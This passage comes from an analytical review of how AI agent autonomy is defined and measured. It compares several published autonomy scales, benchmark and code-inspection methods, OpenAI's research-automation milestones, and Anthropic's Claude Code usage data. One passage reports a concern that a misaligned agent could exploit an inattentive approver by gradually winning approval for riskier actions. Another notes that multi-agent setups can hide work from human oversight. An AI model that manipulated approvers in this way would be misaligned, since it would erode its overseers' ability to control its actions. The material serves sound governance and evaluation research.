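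Safin and Balta argue that developers cannot set autonomy and agency independently in regulated work. As an agent's autonomy rises, people have fewer chances to correct its errors, so the organisation has to restrict what the agent can do. They think an agent that monitors new legislation and writes briefings is workable at high autonomy because it changes no official records, but one that files contracts by itself faces much greater technical and legal obstacles. They reason qualitatively and do not measure the trade-off. Their argument is compatible with the calculator example, since two properties can be distinct even if some combinations are unwise.

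Safin and Balta say that they adapt Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels, but they change what Level 5 means. For Feng and colleagues, a Level 5 user can only watch the agent or shut it down. Safin and Balta's Level 5 human "monitors and can intervene", and in their example a supervisor reviews the exceptions that the agent flags. Depending on what the supervisor can do about those exceptions, Feng and colleagues might put that agent at Level 4.

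### Autonomy as one part of a profile

In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system separately on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and call the four grades together its agentic profile. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control, and adapt its grades from the SAE levels of driving automation.

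- A.0: the system acts only as the principal dictates.
- A.1: it can do one automated task, and the principal directly oversees everything else.
- A.2: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal must stay engaged and ready to take over.
- A.3: it can do most tasks independently, but relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- A.4: it can do all tasks independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it outside them.
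- A.5: it can do all tasks without oversight or control.

Most of these grades are defined by what the system "can" do, so the scale is mainly about ability. Several are also defined by what the principal must do, which is part of the human's role. The driving levels that the scale comes from mix the two in the same way. The step from A.1 to A.2 also depends partly on how many tasks the system can do, which is close to generality.

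Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use a grid to grade efficacy, which is how far a system can perceive and change its environment. The grade depends on how much control the system has and on whether the environment is simulated, mediated or physical. In a mediated environment, the system affects the real world only through people. The grid is equivalent to the formula *c* + *e* − 1, where *c* is 1, 2 or 3 for constrained, intermediate or comprehensive control, and *e* is 1, 2 or 3 for a simulated, mediated or physical environment. The exception is a system that can only observe, which always gets 0.

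A program with complete control of a simulation therefore gets 3 + 1 − 1 = 3, and a robot with a few permitted movements also gets 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. The two probably don't need the same safeguards. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as a rough guide for use in advance, and say its weights may need adjusting for particular uses.

Goal complexity ranges from having no goal, to pursuing a single goal directly, to balancing many subgoals, to generating new goals. A system's goal complexity can differ from its generality. 凤凰网's *Google DeepMind团队Nature发文* (2026), a Chinese news report on a later version of the work, gives the example of a system managing the world's air traffic, which would have very complex goals in a single field. A simple household assistant might do easy jobs in many fields.

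Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Main reasons for the autonomy grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 | It chooses its moves without oversight, but people start and end games and deal with technical problems |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | A.2 | E.2 | GC.3 | G.3 | It writes answers by itself, but people start tasks and verify the output |
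| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 | It carries out long sequences of actions without direct supervision |
| A Waymo self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 | It drives without human control, but may ask remote staff for help in unusual cases |

The ratings support the case for a profile, because a single ranking from less to more "agentic" could not show how the systems differ in both autonomy and generality. The Waymo car has the highest autonomy grade of the four but a lower generality grade than either language model. AlphaGo has more autonomy than ChatGPT-3.5 but far less generality.

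Some grades are debatable. AlphaGo gets A.3, which means it relies on its principal for critical decisions, but nobody helps it with difficult moves. The people around it start games and fix equipment. It seems closer to A.4, which allows a system to be fully independent in certain circumstances, because it plays independently within the rules of Go. Someone who counts running the tournament as part of the task would disagree with that higher grade.

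Comparing the two language models also doesn't isolate how tools affect a profile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores one grade higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but it is also a stronger model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that tools, memory or a new deployment can change the profile of the same base model, and they recommend reassessing agents for each deployment. Comparing one model with and without tools would better illustrate the effect of tools.

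*Nature* published the later version as a perspective article in August 2026. According to 凤凰网, it has the same four properties and the same four example systems, but it changes the definition of an agent. The preprint defined agents as systems that act across "multiple domains", which would seem to exclude AlphaGo. As 凤凰网 reports it, the later definition requires one or more domains. 凤凰网 also says that the framework is still conceptual and has no usable quantitative measures. Without them, two assessors who disagree about a grade have no test to settle it.

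### Control over the program

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rate how much of a program's running a model controls. As the level rises, the user provides less input and the developer writes less of the code that determines what happens. Their five levels are easiest to follow with a program that handles a shop's email:

- Simple processor: the model summarises each message, and the program displays the summary. The model has no effect on what the program does next.
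- Router: the model decides whether a message is a complaint, and the program follows one of two paths that the developer wrote.
- Tool call: the model chooses a function and its inputs, such as a refund of $40 to a certain customer.
- Multi-step agent: the model also decides what to do after that and when to stop. The developer still decides which functions exist.
- Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

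The developer has a larger role in this scale than in most of the others. In a router, the developer decides in advance everything that can happen to a message, and the model only chooses among those options. In a multi-step agent, the developer may not be able to predict the order or number of steps. A reviewer could find a program's level by reading its code, without watching users.

But the code that runs the model does not necessarily show whether anyone is supervising. Mitchell and colleagues would call the email program a multi-step agent whether an employee watches every refund or nobody is watching. The research agent that Feng and colleagues imagine has a tool for running code. If it writes and runs code at all five of their levels, it could stay at Mitchell and colleagues' top level even when the user is an operator who approves each action.

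In their introduction, Mitchell and colleagues describe fully autonomous agents as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints", but their table of levels mentions only creating and executing new code. An agent that writes and runs a short script inside a sealed test environment fits the table's description but perhaps not the introduction's. The difference matters because they argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, and many ordinary coding assistants write and run scripts.

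### How the scales compare

The table below matches the scales by how the human and the system divide the work. It includes a scale from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), as Lassiter and Bent describe it. Its levels depend on whether a human decides on an action, approves it, can stop it or has no part in it. The matches are approximate because the authors were not all rating the same thing.

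| Division of work | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Morris and colleagues: the AI's role | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel: autonomy grade | OECD: action autonomy | Mitchell and colleagues: program usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human plans; system helps on request | 1: Operator | 1: Tool, or 2: Consultant | A.0 to A.2 | None if it only recommends; low if it acts after approval | Simple processor or higher |
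| Human and system share the work | 2: Collaborator | 3: Collaborator | A.2 or A.3 | Low or medium | Multi-step agent or higher |
| System leads and asks for advice | 3: Consultant | 4: Expert | A.3 | Low or medium | Multi-step agent or higher |
| System leads and contacts the human only for approval or when stuck | 4: Approver | 4: Expert, or 5: Agent | A.3 or A.4 | Low for actions that need approval; medium or high for the rest | Multi-step agent or higher |
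| System works with no human input | 5: Observer | 5: Agent | A.4 or A.5 | Medium if someone can stop it; high if nobody is involved | Multi-step agent or higher |

Morris and colleagues use "consultant" for an AI that contributes only when a human calls on it, while Feng and colleagues use it for a user who advises an agent that leads the work. If a hospital allowed AI "up to consultant level", the rule's meaning would depend on the scale. On Morris and colleagues' scale, a doctor could ask the system for a second opinion but would stay in charge of the case. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the system could manage the diagnosis and ask the doctor for her views.

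The word "operator" causes a smaller confusion because Feng and colleagues use it for the user's role at Level 1 but place OpenAI's product named Operator at Level 2. They warn readers about this in a footnote.

Needing human approval ranks near the top of Feng and colleagues' scale but near the bottom of the OECD's, because Feng and colleagues rate the user's part in the whole job and the OECD rates the individual action. For example, an agent that works alone for a day and then asks permission to send one email is at Feng and colleagues' Level 4, because the user does so little. On the OECD scale, sending the email has low action autonomy, because the agent cannot send it until a human agrees.

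The top levels also differ more than their names suggest. Morris and colleagues expect a Level 5 agent to determine when to consult a human. An agent at Feng and colleagues' Level 5 has no way of consulting anyone, so an agent that met Morris and colleagues' expectation would belong at Feng and colleagues' Level 4. Mitchell and colleagues require the system to write new code, which a car does not need to do to drive itself. A developer's claim to have built a "fully autonomous" system could therefore be true on only one of these scales.

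### Three hard cases

Feng and colleagues' autonomy levels describe an agent's design, so a weak agent can have a higher level than a strong one. An agent designed to work alone and contact the user only when stuck is at Level 4, even if it is so weak that it gets stuck in eight tasks out of ten. A strong legal-research agent that also asks a question in eight tasks out of ten, because its developer wants a lawyer to choose the strategy, is at Level 3. Counting questions would make the two look equally autonomous.

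How to reduce the questions depends on their cause. A better model would probably make the weak agent ask less, but the research agent would keep asking until its developer changed the design. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's A.3 does not clearly separate the two, because both agents "rely" on a human, even though the weak agent needs the help and the research agent is following instructions.

A weak agent that fails to notice its mistakes will ask few questions and appear independent in the log, so asking rarely doesn't prove ability. Asking at the right moment takes some skill, which Morris and colleagues count towards generality.

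Safin and Balta describe a public-sector system that uses this skill. It sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the department responsible. An earlier design required an expert to approve every dispatch. As the sorting became more accurate, the developers removed that step and had the system refer a document to an expert only when its confidence fell below a threshold. Safin and Balta rate the system at autonomy Level 5 for documents it is confident about and Level 4 for the others, so its level can change between documents. This works only if the system's confidence predicts its accuracy well.

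Suppose a clerk approves two hundred payments a day without reading them. He is an approver by design, so the agent is at Feng and colleagues' Level 4, and its payments have low action autonomy on the OECD scale. Lassiter and Bent's intervention rate counts approvals, so it would be 100 percent. But the same payments would have gone out without him. To show this, a measure of behaviour would have to count the decisions he changed, which here is zero.

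Even that count is ambiguous, because a careful clerk with an excellent agent might also change nothing. To tell the two clerks apart, the company would need to know whether each would notice a bad payment. Feng and colleagues list meaningless approvals as an open problem at Level 4. They also worry that a misaligned agent could exploit an inattentive user by gradually getting approval for riskier actions. In a related example, one agent can earn money alone and another can do so only with a user's approval. They argue that if the approval is a formality, the two agents pose similar risks, even though only the first would pass a test of what agents achieve alone.

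The last case is an agent whose user is another AI. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot asks a specialist medical agent for information. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent does not become the chatbot's user if it asks for clarification, because the chatbot started their exchange.

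Under this definition, an agent can have low autonomy without any human being involved. The medical agent would be at Level 1 if it waited for the chatbot's instructions at every step, even if the patient knew nothing about it. Morris and colleagues and the OECD define their levels by what a human does, so they would rate the agent differently. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that external control usually comes from people but can come from another AI system, so either rating could fit their account.

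Feng and colleagues' definition is useful to an engineer connecting several agents. They point out that if every agent in a system were at Level 1, all of them would be waiting for someone to assign tasks. But the definition can mislead someone who wants to know how much people are involved. If the company with the invoice agent replaces its clerk with a second model that approves payments, the invoice agent stays at Level 4 because it still has an approver. Safin and Balta say that replacing a person with another agent in this way raises the autonomy of the whole system.

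The two ratings are compatible because one describes the invoice agent's relation to its approver and the other describes the whole system's relation to people. On Feng and colleagues' scale, an approver can be a program, so if a company wants a person to check large payments, its rule should specify that the approver is a person.

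## Whether autonomy can be set and measured independently of capability

If capability and autonomy deserve separate ratings, people should be able to change or measure one without touching the other. That claim combines four smaller ones:

- A developer can vary how much a human is involved while the model, tools and environment stay the same.
- A tester can rate a system's capability without deciding how much human help it gets.
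- Capability limits how much autonomy will work, and has no other effect on it.
- An evaluator can measure autonomy by itself.

Feng and colleagues argue for the claims about developers and evaluators. Morris and colleagues use "unlocking" to refer to the limit on workable autonomy. The claim about testers usually goes unstated, but a capability rating that changed with the amount of help would not be fully separate from autonomy. Any of these four claims could be false even if the other three are true.

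### Changing the human's role without changing the model

In AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents, a developer can change the human's role with one setting. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) describe its three values in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*. An agent set to "always" seeks human input after every step, one set to "terminate" continues until it gets a command to stop, and one set to "never" doesn't wait for human input. Switching an agent from "always" to "never" leaves its model, tools and computer unchanged, so developers can vary human involvement separately from these, at least in the design.

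The agent will probably do worse once nobody looks at each step, though, because the person who did so was also doing part of the job, such as noticing a dead end or supplying a missing fact. Without her, the agent has to plan, recover from its own errors and recognise when a task is beyond its ability. These are all capabilities, which suggests that autonomy may just be a name for a certain group of them.

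Whether this objection works depends on what "autonomy" means. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel borrow the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, the absence of certain external constraints, and positive freedom, the capacity to pursue goals without assistance. A small child alone in a kitchen has the negative freedom to cook dinner but not the positive freedom. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel define autonomy as something close to positive freedom, which makes it a kind of capability, so under their definition the objection is right. Feng and colleagues' definition is about design and is closer to negative freedom, so under it the objection shows only that some designs will work badly.

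A test of what an agent does alone can fail to measure how well it knows when to ask for help. Suppose two agents each process 100 invoices alone and get 80 right. Both are then allowed to refer 20 invoices to a clerk who never makes mistakes. The first agent refers exactly the 20 it would have got wrong, so all 100 come out right. The second picks its 20 at random, so on average the clerk catches only four of its errors and 84 come out right.

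Evaluators can measure how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures. Lassiter and Bent describe a metric called discrimination, which is the share of all possible pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success. An agent scores 1 if it is always more confident about the success, and about 0.5 if its confidence is random.

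Skill at asking the user is plainly a capability, but it does not fit neatly under "autonomy". On Feng and colleagues' scale, it is useless at the top level, where the agent has nobody to ask, and most useful in the middle, where the user is a consultant or an approver. An agent that gets better at asking could therefore become more useful at Level 3 while gaining nothing at Level 5.

### Every capability score assumes some amount of help

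Testers can't rate a system's capability without deciding how much help it gets. They often choose to give it none, and that choice is easy to overlook.

The nonprofit METR runs one of the best-known tests of AI agents. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* lists three sets of tasks in the test, covering machine-learning research engineering, more general software engineering, and small jobs that involve operating software. The agents do the tasks without human help. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for each agent that predicts its chance of success from that time. The agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An agent with a four-hour horizon would be expected to succeed at about half of the tasks that take an expert four hours.

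The horizon is the amount of human labour that a model can replace at a 50 percent success rate. It does not directly measure how long the model can work independently. Models are usually much faster than people, so an agent might finish a four-hour task in a few minutes. A January 2026 note for METR, by one of the horizon's main authors, lists confusing it with autonomy among the common misreadings. Cihon and colleagues' overview of autonomy scales does include one based on METR's work, which runs from tasks of a few minutes at Level 1 to tasks of a week or a month at Level 5. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest using the time a person needs for a task to measure how complex an agent's goals are.

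The confusion is understandable, because METR's result does include a fact about autonomy, namely how well the agent performs with no help. If the agent could ask a person one question per task, it would probably succeed at longer tasks and have a longer horizon. Let *s*(*m*, *h*) be the success rate of model *m* on a set of tasks when it gets an amount of help *h*. METR measures *s* at *h* = 0, and a test that allowed one question per task would measure it at another value of *h*. Neither measurement gives a "real" capability that is independent of how much human help the model gets.

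OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the opposite situation, where nobody fixed the amount of help in advance. It uses company records to report how OpenAI's researchers used coding agents during the year. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, when it could establish the outcome, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose from January to July. But over the last six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI says that agents still need significant steering, particularly on complex tasks.

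Suppose, for illustration, that agents attempted 100 tasks of that length and succeeded at 60, and that a researcher intervened in 33 of the successes. Without the interventions, the agents might have succeeded at only 27 tasks if every intervention was essential, or at all 60 if none was, assuming no intervention ruined a task that would otherwise have succeeded. Someone who read 60 percent as the agents' success rate when working alone might be overstating it by a factor of about two. OpenAI's figure also treats a task with one short correction the same as a task with ten, and researchers sometimes intervene because they have changed their minds about what they want, not because the agent needs help.

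The same question applies to the humans an AI system is compared with. Morris and colleagues leave open whether those humans should be allowed tools. They suggest that when judging whether a self-driving car is safe enough, it may be better to compare it with a driver who has modern driver-assistance technology than with one who has none. The car's percentile would depend on which driver is used.

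The claim about testers is false as stated, but it needs only a small correction. Water's boiling point depends on air pressure, so chemists report the two together. A capability score that depends on the amount of help allowed still measures capability, but it is incomplete unless that amount is reported too. OpenAI's success rates would be much easier to compare with METR's if the company also published them for the tasks in which no one intervened, although researchers may intervene less often in easier tasks, which would make the agents look more capable than they are.

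### What capability does besides setting a limit

How much autonomy an agent's capability can support depends on the job, partly because jobs require different standards of work. An agent that gets 85 percent of a job right without help may be good enough to tag holiday photos unsupervised but not nearly good enough to pay suppliers. Feng and colleagues point out that a fairly weak agent can work autonomously if its task is simple and well defined.

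Low autonomy can also reduce the performance of a highly capable system. A person who could veto a superhuman chess program's moves would mostly veto good ones. Here *s*(*m*, *h*) falls as *h* rises, so a developer who cares only about results would have a reason to choose the highest autonomy level. The developer can still choose a lower level, for instance to keep the person in control, but the system will perform worse.

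The amount of work people hand to agents also affects autonomy. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. At that ratio, someone who did nothing but watch agents would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Still, people hand over more work as agents get better at it, and unless they also spend more time checking, each piece of work gets less attention. Autonomy can therefore rise without any developer deciding to raise it.

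A researcher can still set autonomy separately from capability by running fewer agents and watching them closely. But calling capability "only a limit" on autonomy understates its effect. As models improve, people also give up more by supervising them closely instead of letting them work alone, which is one reason to expect the two ratings to rise together in practice.

### Rating an agent by the help it needs

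Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues think this is a mistake and propose an "assisted evaluation" instead, in which a user stands by to help while the agent attempts a set of benchmark tasks. The user can be a person or another AI system, and records every kind of help given. The aim is to find the least user involvement the agent needs to reach a pass mark, *T*, which the evaluator chooses. Feng and colleagues outline the procedure but do not test it on an agent.

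Suppose the evaluator sets the pass mark at 80 percent of tasks. The scores below are invented.

1. The agent works alone. If it reached 80 percent, the evaluator would rate it Level 5, but it scores 60.
2. The user now approves or rejects actions, as at Level 4. The agent scores 70, which is still too low.
3. The user also gives advice and states preferences, as at Level 3. The agent scores 85 and passes.
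4. The evaluator reads the records of what the user did, compares them with the descriptions of the five levels, and rates the agent Level 3.

If the agent had failed with advice as well, the user would have gone on to share the work and finally to direct it.

Next, the developer replaces the model with a better one and changes nothing else. The agent still has the same screens for asking advice and the same instruction to consult the user about its plan. It now scores 82 alone, so it passes in the first round and the evaluator rates it Level 5. By Feng and colleagues' definition, its autonomy has not changed, because the developer designed it for the same amount of user involvement. Users have no way to give input to a Level 5 agent as they define it, but they can still give input to this one.

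Changing the pass mark alone can have the same effect. With the original scores, the agent would be Level 5 at a pass mark of 55 percent, Level 4 at 65 percent, and Level 2 or lower at 90 percent. A stricter evaluator would therefore rate the same software as less autonomous.

Feng and colleagues describe their test as a search for the minimum involvement needed, so they might fairly answer that it does what they say it does. But they also intend it to check a developer's claim about an agent's level, and that claim is about design. In the notation above, their assisted evaluation finds the smallest *h* for which *s*(*m*, *h*) reaches *T*. An ordinary benchmark measures the same relationship between help and success, but it fixes *h* and reports *s*. The assisted evaluation is therefore a capability test with an unusual unit, the amount of help needed, and its natural result is a measure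 of feasible autonomy.

The rating can also reflect an agent's design, but this effect is hard to interpret. Suppose an agent could do every task alone, but its developer makes it wait for approval before each action. It would fail if left alone, because it would wait forever, but would pass in the round meant for Level 4, where someone could approve its actions. Yet Feng and colleagues' description of Level 1 includes agents that need approval before they act, so the evaluator would have to read the records and correct the rating. An agent that passes only with approvals may have a cautious developer, or it may make mistakes that a user has to block. An evaluator could distinguish these cases by adding a round in which the user approves everything automatically. If the agent still passed, it needed permission but no help.

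The helper's ability also affects the rating. An expert reviewer might reject enough bad actions to raise the agent from 70 to 80 percent in the approval round, which would make it Level 4. With a novice, the agent might reach only 75 percent even with advice in the next round, which would put it below Level 3. If the standby user is a strong AI model, it might do most of the reasoning. The procedure also repeats the same tasks in each round, so the user may know the answers by the time advice is allowed. Evaluators would need different users or new tasks for each round.

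The assessment is also resource-intensive, a problem Feng and colleagues acknowledge. Rating an agent Level 1 takes five rounds. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 computer tasks that they mention as an example, that would be 1,845 attempts, with a user standing by for 1,476 of them. They suggest starting at the level the evaluator expects and moving up or down from there.

### Rating an agent by its code

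Cihon and colleagues take the opposite approach and never run the agent. They read the software that connects a model to its tools and users, and score five attributes as lower, middle or higher:

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and to the computer it runs on |
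| Orchestration of agents | Fixed in advance | No set end to their exchanges |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs |

They group actions and environment under "impact" and the other three attributes under "oversight". For each attribute, they looked for particular settings in the code, such as the one that controls whether an agent waits for human input.

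Three researchers scored ten applications that developers had built with AutoGen. Seven received the highest autonomy score for human involvement, and eight received the highest for actions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the raters' agreement was 0.64 overall, 0.65 for human involvement and only 0.30 for actions. Agreement on actions was lower partly because developers can add tools that do not appear in the standard settings. Ten applications are too few to generalize to other agents, and a score of 0.65 still allows considerable disagreement. But the result gives some support to the claim that autonomy can be measured independently of capability, because the raters mostly agreed about human involvement without any information about how well the agents worked.

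Using a better model would not change a rating of this kind, since none of the five attributes depends on the model. For anyone who wants to know what the developer chose, this is the main advantage over the assisted evaluation. However, the full set of scores still mixes autonomy with affordances. For example, letting an agent run arbitrary code raises its score for actions even if a person still checks every step. Someone who wants to measure autonomy as human involvement should look mainly at the oversight attributes and report impact separately.

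The code can also be misleading about how much oversight there is. In some AutoGen applications, one agent talks to the user while a group of others works behind it without asking for human input. A reviewer would find a human in the loop, but that person sees only the agent in front. Even an agent set to "always" ask for human input can continue after a delay if the developer gave it an automatic reply. Cihon and colleagues wonder how to compare an agent that asks for approval after every mouse click with one that asks only after several search tools have failed, and conclude that the answer may depend on which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a low-effort first step, but object that it doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact.

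The two methods react differently to the same changes:

| Change to the agent or the test | Test without help | Assisted evaluation | Code inspection of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better model, same design | Score rises | Level can rise | No change |
| Same model, but the agent must now wait for approval | Agent fails unless the tester switches the requirement off | Level can fall | Rating can fall |
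| More skilled person standing by | No change | Level can rise | No change |

An evaluator can measure designed autonomy without measuring capability, though not very precisely. Feasible autonomy is what a system can do with a given amount of help, so no test could measure it apart from capability. Evaluators also can't determine from an agent's code or a benchmark what the agent does when real users give it real permissions.

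### Why two milestones can be years apart

Forecasts about AI often give a date for a system that "can do" some kind of work. Such a date means little unless the forecaster also says how much help the system is allowed. This is true even if the forecaster, like Morris and colleagues, considers what a system could do rather than whether it has been deployed. A system might be able to replace nine workers out of ten if the tenth supervises it, but none without supervision.

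Two of OpenAI's targets illustrate this. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the intern target by its own measurements. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

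This milestone concerns the system's potential, and its definition allows human help. The frequent interventions in longer tasks therefore don't contradict OpenAI's claim, but they would be serious evidence against a claim that the system could do the same tasks alone. METR's test can't settle that stronger claim at present, because METR considers its horizons above 16 hours unreliable and a few days of research is longer than that. In January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite were eight hours or longer, according to METR's announcement of its updated tasks.

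Judgements of potential can come even earlier. In July 2026 Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. An intern also works under direction, so he was comparing the two with roughly the same amount of help. His preference suggests that at least one expert user already found the model useful in that role about two months before OpenAI declared the milestone.

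Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher, OpenAI's second target, as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input or supervision. The first target, set for 18 months earlier, is a system that does tasks people define. OpenAI says that the automated researcher, too, should work "under human supervision", and it gives no date for unsupervised research.

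Part of the gap between assisted and unassisted work is technical. Suppose an agent that can consult a person handles tasks *k* times as long as it can alone, at the same success rate, and that both lengths double every *d* months. The agent working alone will then reach any given task length *d* × log₂(*k*) months after the agent with help. If *k* is 8 and *d* is 6, the delay is three doublings, or 18 months. Nobody has measured *k* for research, so this is only an illustration. A higher standard of reliability would lengthen the delay, because a laboratory that accepts 50 percent success when someone checks the work would want much more before it stopped checking.

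The rest of the gap depends on permission and need not follow any trend. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems, and that any decision to go further must depend on whether human control can be preserved. A laboratory could have a model capable of unsupervised research for years and never allow it to work that way. It could also allow this too early, since it can switch off requests for approval however capable the model is. Two forecasters could agree on how fast models will improve and still give dates years apart for "automated research", because one means what a system can do with a researcher at hand and the other means work that a laboratory leaves entirely to the system.

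## What deployed systems show about granted and exercised autonomy

Companies that run agents for many customers can see how much independence people give an agent and how much of it the agent uses, which benchmarks and code cannot show. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, drew on two sources of such data for *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026): Claude Code, its agent for programmers, and the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own products. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but it cannot reliably link API requests into sessions. For the API, it therefore analysed 998,481 separate tool calls, each a single action such as running code or sending a message. Privacy constraints kept its staff from reading the underlying data, so they had Claude classify it.

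### How programmers supervise Claude Code

Anthropic measured exercised autonomy in Claude Code by the length of a turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds and has hardly changed. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, however, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. By the time Anthropic published, it had fallen to about 42 minutes. To explain the fall, Anthropic suggests that the doubling of Claude Code users between January and mid-February may have changed the mix of work, and that people returning from holiday may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined tasks.

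Turn length is a rough measure of independence because a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn. An agent could therefore become more independent while its turns got shorter.

Granted autonomy is easier to observe than exercised autonomy. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can turn on automatic approval for all actions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions do this in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 do it in over 40 percent. Growing trust may explain the difference, but the heavy users may also have been readier to trust the tool from the start. The data cover only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day, which is unusually heavy use.

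Experienced users interrupt Claude in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to step in, while experienced users let Claude run and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. An interruption shows that someone was watching, but experiments on supervisors are needed to find out whether they catch the errors that matter.

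A Claude Code user who turns off approvals can still stop the agent, correct it and let it continue. This role is closer to a collaborator or a consultant than to an observer in Feng and colleagues' sense, who can only watch the agent or shut it down. A log of approvals alone would omit these interventions, so experienced users would appear barely involved.

Claude also limits its own independence by stopping to ask questions. It does this more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason, at 35 percent of these stops, is to offer the user a choice between approaches. In another 11 percent, Claude asks for approval or confirmation, and in 12 percent it requests a password or other access. Requests for access have more to do with affordances than autonomy, since Claude could not have continued without that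 access. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, but warns that the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

Exercised autonomy can stay below granted autonomy for hours at a time, for reasons that would not appear on a settings page. Anthropic describes exercised autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product".

The API data cover a wider range of work. Claude judged that 73 percent of the tool calls had a human in the loop in some way, and that only 0.8 percent were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. People were involved in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of them, even if a cautious manager might want more oversight of complex work. The figures for human involvement are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes detected a person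 where there was none. But a customer's staff may review work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while trading cryptocurrency scored 2.2 for risk and 7.7 for autonomy. Few groups scored high on both. But Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real, and it suspects that many of the riskiest actions were security tests. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where people can test the output before relying on it, so the pattern may not hold in medicine or finance.

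### Deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that there is a "significant deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. For example, an invoice agent might be able to pay repeat bills reliably on its own but still wait for a clerk to sign off on each one.

Anthropic's first argument is that the longest turns grew smoothly across model releases. If capability alone determined their length, each release should have caused a jump. But Anthropic plotted a seven-day average, which would blur a jump, and users don't all change their habits on the day of a release. Even smooth growth would show only that something besides capability was changing, such as trust or the product, not how much more independence Claude could have had before its work got worse.

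The second argument is based on how Anthropic's own staff used Claude Code. From August to December 2025, its success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Many of the earlier interventions may have been unnecessary, but a better model would produce the same two trends without any overhang, because it would make fewer mistakes and need less help. Interventions can also fall for reasons unrelated to mistakes. Among Claude Code users generally, only 32 percent of interruptions were to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and users sometimes interrupted because they wanted to do the next step themselves.

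Anthropic's data make an overhang plausible, particularly for routine programming, but they don't show how large it is. A direct test would randomly assign some sessions to run without approvals and compare the results.

Comparing turn length with METR's time horizons can exaggerate the gap between what models can do and the autonomy they exercise in practice, because the two measure different things. METR estimated a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, based on how long tasks would take a person. Anthropic measured how long Claude actually ran, and even the 99.9th-percentile turn lasted only about 42 minutes. An agent that worked seven times as fast as a human expert would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, and the gap would disappear. METR's agents also fail half the time on tasks at the horizon, and few users would leave an agent alone at that failure rate. Anthropic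 acknowledges that the two figures are not directly comparable, but still takes them together as a sign that people give models less latitude than they can handle.

It is hard to avoid confusing a model's time horizon with how long it can work. METR later measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports this as a finding that the model "could work for" that long. Anthropic had explained four months before that report that the horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work.

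Exercised autonomy has probably grown since the study too. In its June report on the economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) wrote that most use a year earlier had been conversation, but that sessions increasingly consist of long-running agentic tasks.

### Thirty products on one scale

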